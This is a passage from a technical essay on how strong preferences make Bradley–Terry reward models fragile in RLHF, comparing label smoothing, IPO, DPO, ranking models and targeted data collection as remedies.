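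Strong preferences are still involved, though. Both decisive votes were upsets in which a leading GPT-4 model lost to a much weaker one, once to Vicuna-13b and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7B. (The paper is inconsistent about which GPT-4 version lost and which led, but removing a defeat can only help the loser, so the loser must have been the version in second place.) When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it judged that a typical user would have preferred GPT-4's answer both times.

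Upsets carry a lot of weight because each vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the gap between the result and the predicted probability. A loss to an equal pulls with a force of 0.5, but a loss in a match the model had a 95% chance of winning pulls with a force of 0.95. The two versions of GPT-4 were like i and j in the earlier example. Both were far ahead of a common opponent, and one dissenting vote in a hundred could decide which of them looked better.

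This kind of fragility can also occur without upsets. Removing a single vote from a direct match between the models in tenth and eleventh place made them swap positions. But when Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575 of them, the leader stayed in first place in 77 of 100 trials.

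## What follows for training reward models

Xu and Kankanhalli recommend that developers either accept fragile predictions or weaken the strong preferences that cause them. They also recommend collecting rankings of three or more answers to reduce the fragility. Both recommendations start from a result about the probabilities of three options, while a reward model is a network that scores any answer to any prompt.

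### How the result carries over to RLHF

In the earlier example, a hundred people compared i with k and another hundred compared k with j. Real training data rarely contain such chains. According to *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), preference datasets typically hold a single comparison between any two answers to a prompt. Many prompts have only two answers, so there is no third answer to compare them with.

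The link runs through the network's weights instead. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that Bradley–Terry in principle needs a separate model for each prompt, but a reward model uses one set of weights for all of them. Suppose that on some prompts, labellers prefer a polite answer to an equally good rude one 99% of the time. On other prompts, they prefer a correct answer to an equally polite wrong one 98% of the time. If the network adds penalties, with 4.60 for rudeness and 3.89 for an error, then on a new prompt a polite wrong answer beats a rude correct one with probability 0.669. This is the earlier example with a faultless answer as k, so the prediction is just as sensitive, even if nobody has written that answer. Real networks don't add penalties so neatly, so the example shows where the instability comes from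 but not how large it is.

RLHF also trains the language model on scores rather than probabilities. In the ideal solution, a score difference of d multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e^(d/β). An error in a large score difference barely changes the probability given by the logistic curve, but it can change these odds a lot. The two reward models that learned 0.9801 and 0.9999 for i over k score i above j by 0.005 and 5.3, respectively. If the starting model writes i and j equally often and β is 1, the first reward model leaves the odds almost even, while the second makes i 204 times as likely as j.

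With β at 0.1, even the correct difference of 0.70 would make the language model choose i over j 99.9% of the time, so which answer is ahead matters most. With a hundred votes on each link, j would be ahead of i in 18% of samples, and they would tie in another 21%.

### Unanimous labels and unbounded scores

When each pair has one label, every pair is unanimous, so the logistic loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, from 0.010 at a difference of 4.6 to 0.0001 at 9.2, and no finite difference minimises it. Fang and colleagues cite the exact condition for a finite solution, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. However the options are split into two groups, each group must contain an option that has beaten one in the other group. Two answers compared by a single vote cannot meet this condition, because only one of them has won.

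Reward models still produce finite scores, because the same weights must fit many prompts and because developers stop training early or penalise large scores. The size of a large score difference therefore depends on the training procedure as well as on the strength of people's preferences.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that unanimous labels also disable the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the score difference d is infinite, e^(d/β) is infinite however large the penalty's weight β is, and the ideal language model never writes the losing answer. This can happen even when people disagree, because if 80% of them prefer an answer, three labellers will all choose it 51% of the time.

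They think ordinary RLHF suffers less because reward models underfit such data in practice, and the finite scores they give keep the penalty effective to some degree. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes how, when the penalty has no effect at all, the language model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer and ignores minority preferences.

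Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the log-odds in the objective with the probability itself. An answer's reward becomes its average chance of beating the answers in the comparison data, which can't exceed 1. Suppose the data contain two answers equally often, and people prefer the first with probability p. DPO's ideal solution shifts the log-odds between them by ln(p/(1−p))/β, and IPO's shifts them by (p − ½)/β. With β at 0.1, the shifts are:

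| Preference probability | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.9999 | 92.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 | no limit | 5.0 |

An error that changes a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 moves the DPO solution by 46 and the IPO solution by 0.1. The drawback of IPO is that it treats a near-certain preference as only slightly stronger than a 90% one. The reward also depends on which responses the developer samples for comparison. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses this dependence.

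*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) changes the penalty instead. DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting, but a large β biases the result. A chi-squared penalty on drift from the reference model works with a smaller β.

### Weakening strong preferences

Xu and Kankanhalli call the choice between fragility and weaker preferences a fundamental trade-off, but they don't work out the downsides of weaker preferences. Label smoothing, a common way to weaken preferences, treats every label as if it had a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 5%, a preference probability of p in the data becomes a training target of 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p).

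In the example, 0.99 becomes 0.941 and 0.02 becomes 0.068. The odds are then 15.95 and 0.073. Their product is 1.16, so the predicted probability of i over j is 0.538. The steepness formula gives 0.538 × 0.462 / (0.941 × 0.059) = 4.5. Since the target moves by 0.9 for each unit of change in the data, the steepness with respect to the data is 4.0.

| i over k, in the data | Prediction, unsmoothed | Prediction, smoothed | Steepness, unsmoothed | Steepness, smoothed |
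|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 12.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.669 | 0.538 | 22.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.995 | 0.580 | 48.5 | 4.6 |

(All rows use 0.02 for k over j in the data.)

Smoothing also prevents infinite scores, because unanimous labels now give a target of 0.95 and a score difference of ln 19, or 2.94. But if the true probability behind those labels is 0.9999, people almost always prefer i to j, while the smoothed model gives that preference a probability of 0.58.

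Smoothing also doesn't make the model more likely to rank the right answer higher. It applies the same rule to i's record against k and j's record against k, so whichever answer led before still leads. The 18% of samples that put j ahead would still do so, but by a smaller margin.

The bias is harmless for ordinary matters of taste, where a preference of 0.6 becomes 0.59. It matters more for prohibitions that developers intend to be near-absolute. If people prefer a refusal to a dangerous answer with probability 0.9999, smoothing cuts the score difference from 9.2 to 2.9. With β at 1, RLHF would then divide the odds of the dangerous answer by 19 instead of by 9,999. A dangerous answer could also make up 2.9 points by being more detailed or better written. With β at 0.1, the divisor is 19 to the tenth power, so the weaker penalty is largely no longer a concern, but a dangerous answer could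 still make up the 2.9 points.

Xu and Kankanhalli suggest accepting the fragility in models that only suppress unsafe behaviour in a limited domain, and weakening strong preferences in general-purpose models. The first suggestion is reasonable because such models mainly have to separate safe from unsafe answers and can tolerate errors in ranking two safe ones. But general-purpose models have prohibitions too, so developers could smooth the labels for style and helpfulness and leave the labels for prohibitions unchanged.

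Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, provide some evidence that smoothing reduces accuracy. They trained reward models with 10% smoothing and tested them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners. Average accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.0% for a model based on Gemma 2B and from 75.2% to 74.4% for one based on Llama 3B. On safety prompts it fell by about two points for both. RewardBench records only which answer scores higher, so it can't measure whether smoothing made the probabilities more stable.

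### Newer training methods

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 deal with the spread of scores or the strength of preferences, mostly to fix other faults.

Hong and colleagues try to reduce over-optimisation, in which a reward model keeps improving on its training data but stops improving, or gets worse, on new data. Their method, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty on the scores in each training batch. On RM-Bench, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on pairs with subtle differences from 47.8% to 55.7%, but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at 70%. A language model trained using a reward model with a lighter penalty wrote answers about 40% shorter and did slightly better on a chat benchmark.

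Hong and colleagues' penalty squares the average score of the batch, so a pair with scores of +10 and −10 incurs no penalty, although they describe it as a constraint on extreme scores. The penalty fixes the zero point of the scale, which Bradley–Terry leaves free, but doesn't directly limit score differences. It therefore doesn't remedy the sensitivity, even if it narrows the scores indirectly.

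Xie and colleagues found that the size of each training update depends on how differently the network represents the two answers. Answers with similar representations produce small updates even when the model ranks them wrongly. Their method, NormBT, gives such pairs more weight. It raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning prompts from 75.4% to 80.7% for the Gemma model and from 71.7% to 76.9% for the Llama model. The loss on a reweighted pair still keeps falling as the score difference grows, so it doesn't limit how strong a preference can become. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues cite Xu and Kankanhalli.

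Two other methods address the problem more directly, because they collect information about preference strength that a choice between two answers leaves out. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use signals such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. They sort each labeller's comparisons from strongest to weakest and train the network to reproduce that order in its score differences. In simulations, this matched Bradley–Terry's performance with 61% to 83% of the data. The relative sizes of the score differences are then based on evidence from people, but their absolute sizes are not, because once the network has the order right, scaling up all the differences still lowers the loss.

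Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, train on judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. The score difference for the weaker preference becomes a margin that the score difference for the stronger one should exceed. A version built on DPO predicted held-out preferences about eight percentage points more accurately than the best alternative. At first the margins had no upper limit, and the loss fluctuated and could explode during training, so they capped the margins. The cap steadies training without limiting how strong a learned preference can become, because it doesn't apply to the score differences themselves.

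### Longer rankings

Xu and Kankanhalli base their second recommendation on a comparison of Plackett–Luce with Bradley–Terry. Under Plackett–Luce, if two rankings differ only in the order of the last two options, the ratio of their probabilities gives the relative strength of those options. In the chatbot example, the ranking (j, i, k) has a probability of 0.0370 and (j, k, i) has a probability of 0.0041, so the odds of i over k are 9 to 1. Xu and Kankanhalli write the probability of any ranking in terms of such ratios, then ask how fast that probability changes when one of the probabilities in a ratio changes.

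Proposition 2 gives the area in which that rate exceeds M. For the probability of the ranking that puts the two options in the same order as the predicted ranking does, the area is

b² / (6aM²)

For the reverse order, a³ replaces a. (Xu and Kankanhalli write α and β for a and b.) a is at least 1 and grows with the number of options. b is at most 1 and shrinks as rankings get longer, because it is the product of the ranking's other choice probabilities. In Theorem 2, Xu and Kankanhalli state that this area is smaller than the Bradley–Terry area for every M above 1 and K above 2. They conclude that models of longer rankings are more robust.

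When K = 2, the two models are identical, so their sensitive areas should be equal. But with only two options, a and b both equal 1, and Proposition 2 gives an area of 1/(6M²), while the Bradley–Terry area is about 1/(3M²), twice as large. At M = 10, the areas are 0.17% and 0.32%.

The two figures differ because the Bradley–Terry figure describes how the prediction for one pair responds to the probability for another pair, while the Plackett–Luce figure describes how the probability of a whole ranking responds to the probability of another ranking. The Plackett–Luce figure is calculated with the reversed ranking's probability and all the other ratios held fixed, which the model doesn't allow. With two options, the probabilities of the two rankings add up to one, so neither can change alone. With more options, the ratios depend on one another through the scores.

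Long rankings also have small probabilities, which leaves less room for large changes. Five equally good answers have 120 possible rankings, each with a probability of 1/120. For the first-place option in such a ranking, a is 4 and b is 1/24, so the area is 1/(13,824M²), about 4,600 times smaller than under Bradley–Terry. Yet if i, k and j have the same scores under the ranking model and Bradley–Terry, both models give the same probability for every pair, as in the chatbot example, and the prediction for i against j is equally steep. RLHF uses only the scores, so replacing one model with the other gains nothing by itself.

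Longer rankings help because of the data they contain. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, and when people rank i, j and k together, they compare i with j directly. In the 0.99 and 0.02 example, the strengths of i, j and k are in the ratio 99 to 49 to 1, so i or j comes first in more than 99% of rankings, and choosing the first answer is almost the same as comparing i with j. A hundred rankings would therefore give about as precise an estimate of the probability of i over j as a hundred direct comparisons.

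Developers can split rankings into pairs and keep using the Bradley–Terry loss. Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proved in 2023 that this still recovers the right scores as the data grow, although fitting whole rankings uses the data more efficiently. Some datasets already have more answers than training uses. For example, UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, but the version Chittepu and colleagues used keeps one winner and one loser.

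Rankings can also show disagreements that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half of labellers rank three answers i, k, j and the other half rank them j, k, i. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if the labellers had no preference, but the rankings show that k is always in the middle. A single set of scores can't represent the two groups, though Fang and colleagues describe conditions under which mixtures of Plackett–Luce models can.

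However, longer rankings don't bound the scores. In one person's ranking, no answer beats the top one, so the ranking fails Ford's condition just as a single vote does. Xu and Kankanhalli also acknowledge that ranking more answers costs more.

### Choosing which answers to compare

The derivation suggests a simpler remedy, which is to collect direct votes between i and j. The two hundred votes against k carry only about as much weight as three direct votes, so adding a hundred direct votes reduces the weight of the indirect evidence to about 3/103 and the steepness with respect to p_ik from 22.4 to about 0.65. Smoothing lowered the steepness only to 4 and moved the prediction away from the truth, whereas direct votes leave the prediction at 0.669 and the strong preferences intact. With a hundred direct votes, the wrong answer would come out ahead in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

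The trade-off that Xu and Kankanhalli call fundamental holds only for a fixed dataset. A developer who can collect more labels doesn't have to choose between strong preferences and stable predictions.

Developers can't have people compare every pair of answers, but they can use the steepness formula to find the pairs that most need comparing. These are pairs to which the reward model gives similar scores, but whose scores rest on lopsided comparisons with other answers. In RLHF, they often include pairs of answers from the current language model, when the existing labels mostly compare good answers with bad ones. Developers can collect comparisons for these pairs by sampling several answers to a prompt from the current language model and asking people to choose among them.

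Xie and colleagues found that similar answers also get the weakest updates from the standard loss. NormBT could therefore be useful with such data, although they warn that it may amplify noise from near-duplicate answers.

A reward model still has to learn that bad answers are bad, and comparisons of similar answers can help measure even a large difference. Suppose i beats k 99% of the time. With 100 direct votes, the estimate of their score difference has a variance of 1.01. If another answer's score is halfway between theirs, i beats it with probability 0.909, and it beats k with the same probability. Fifty votes on each of these comparisons give a variance of 2/(50 × 0.083) = 0.48, less than half the variance from the same number of direct votes.
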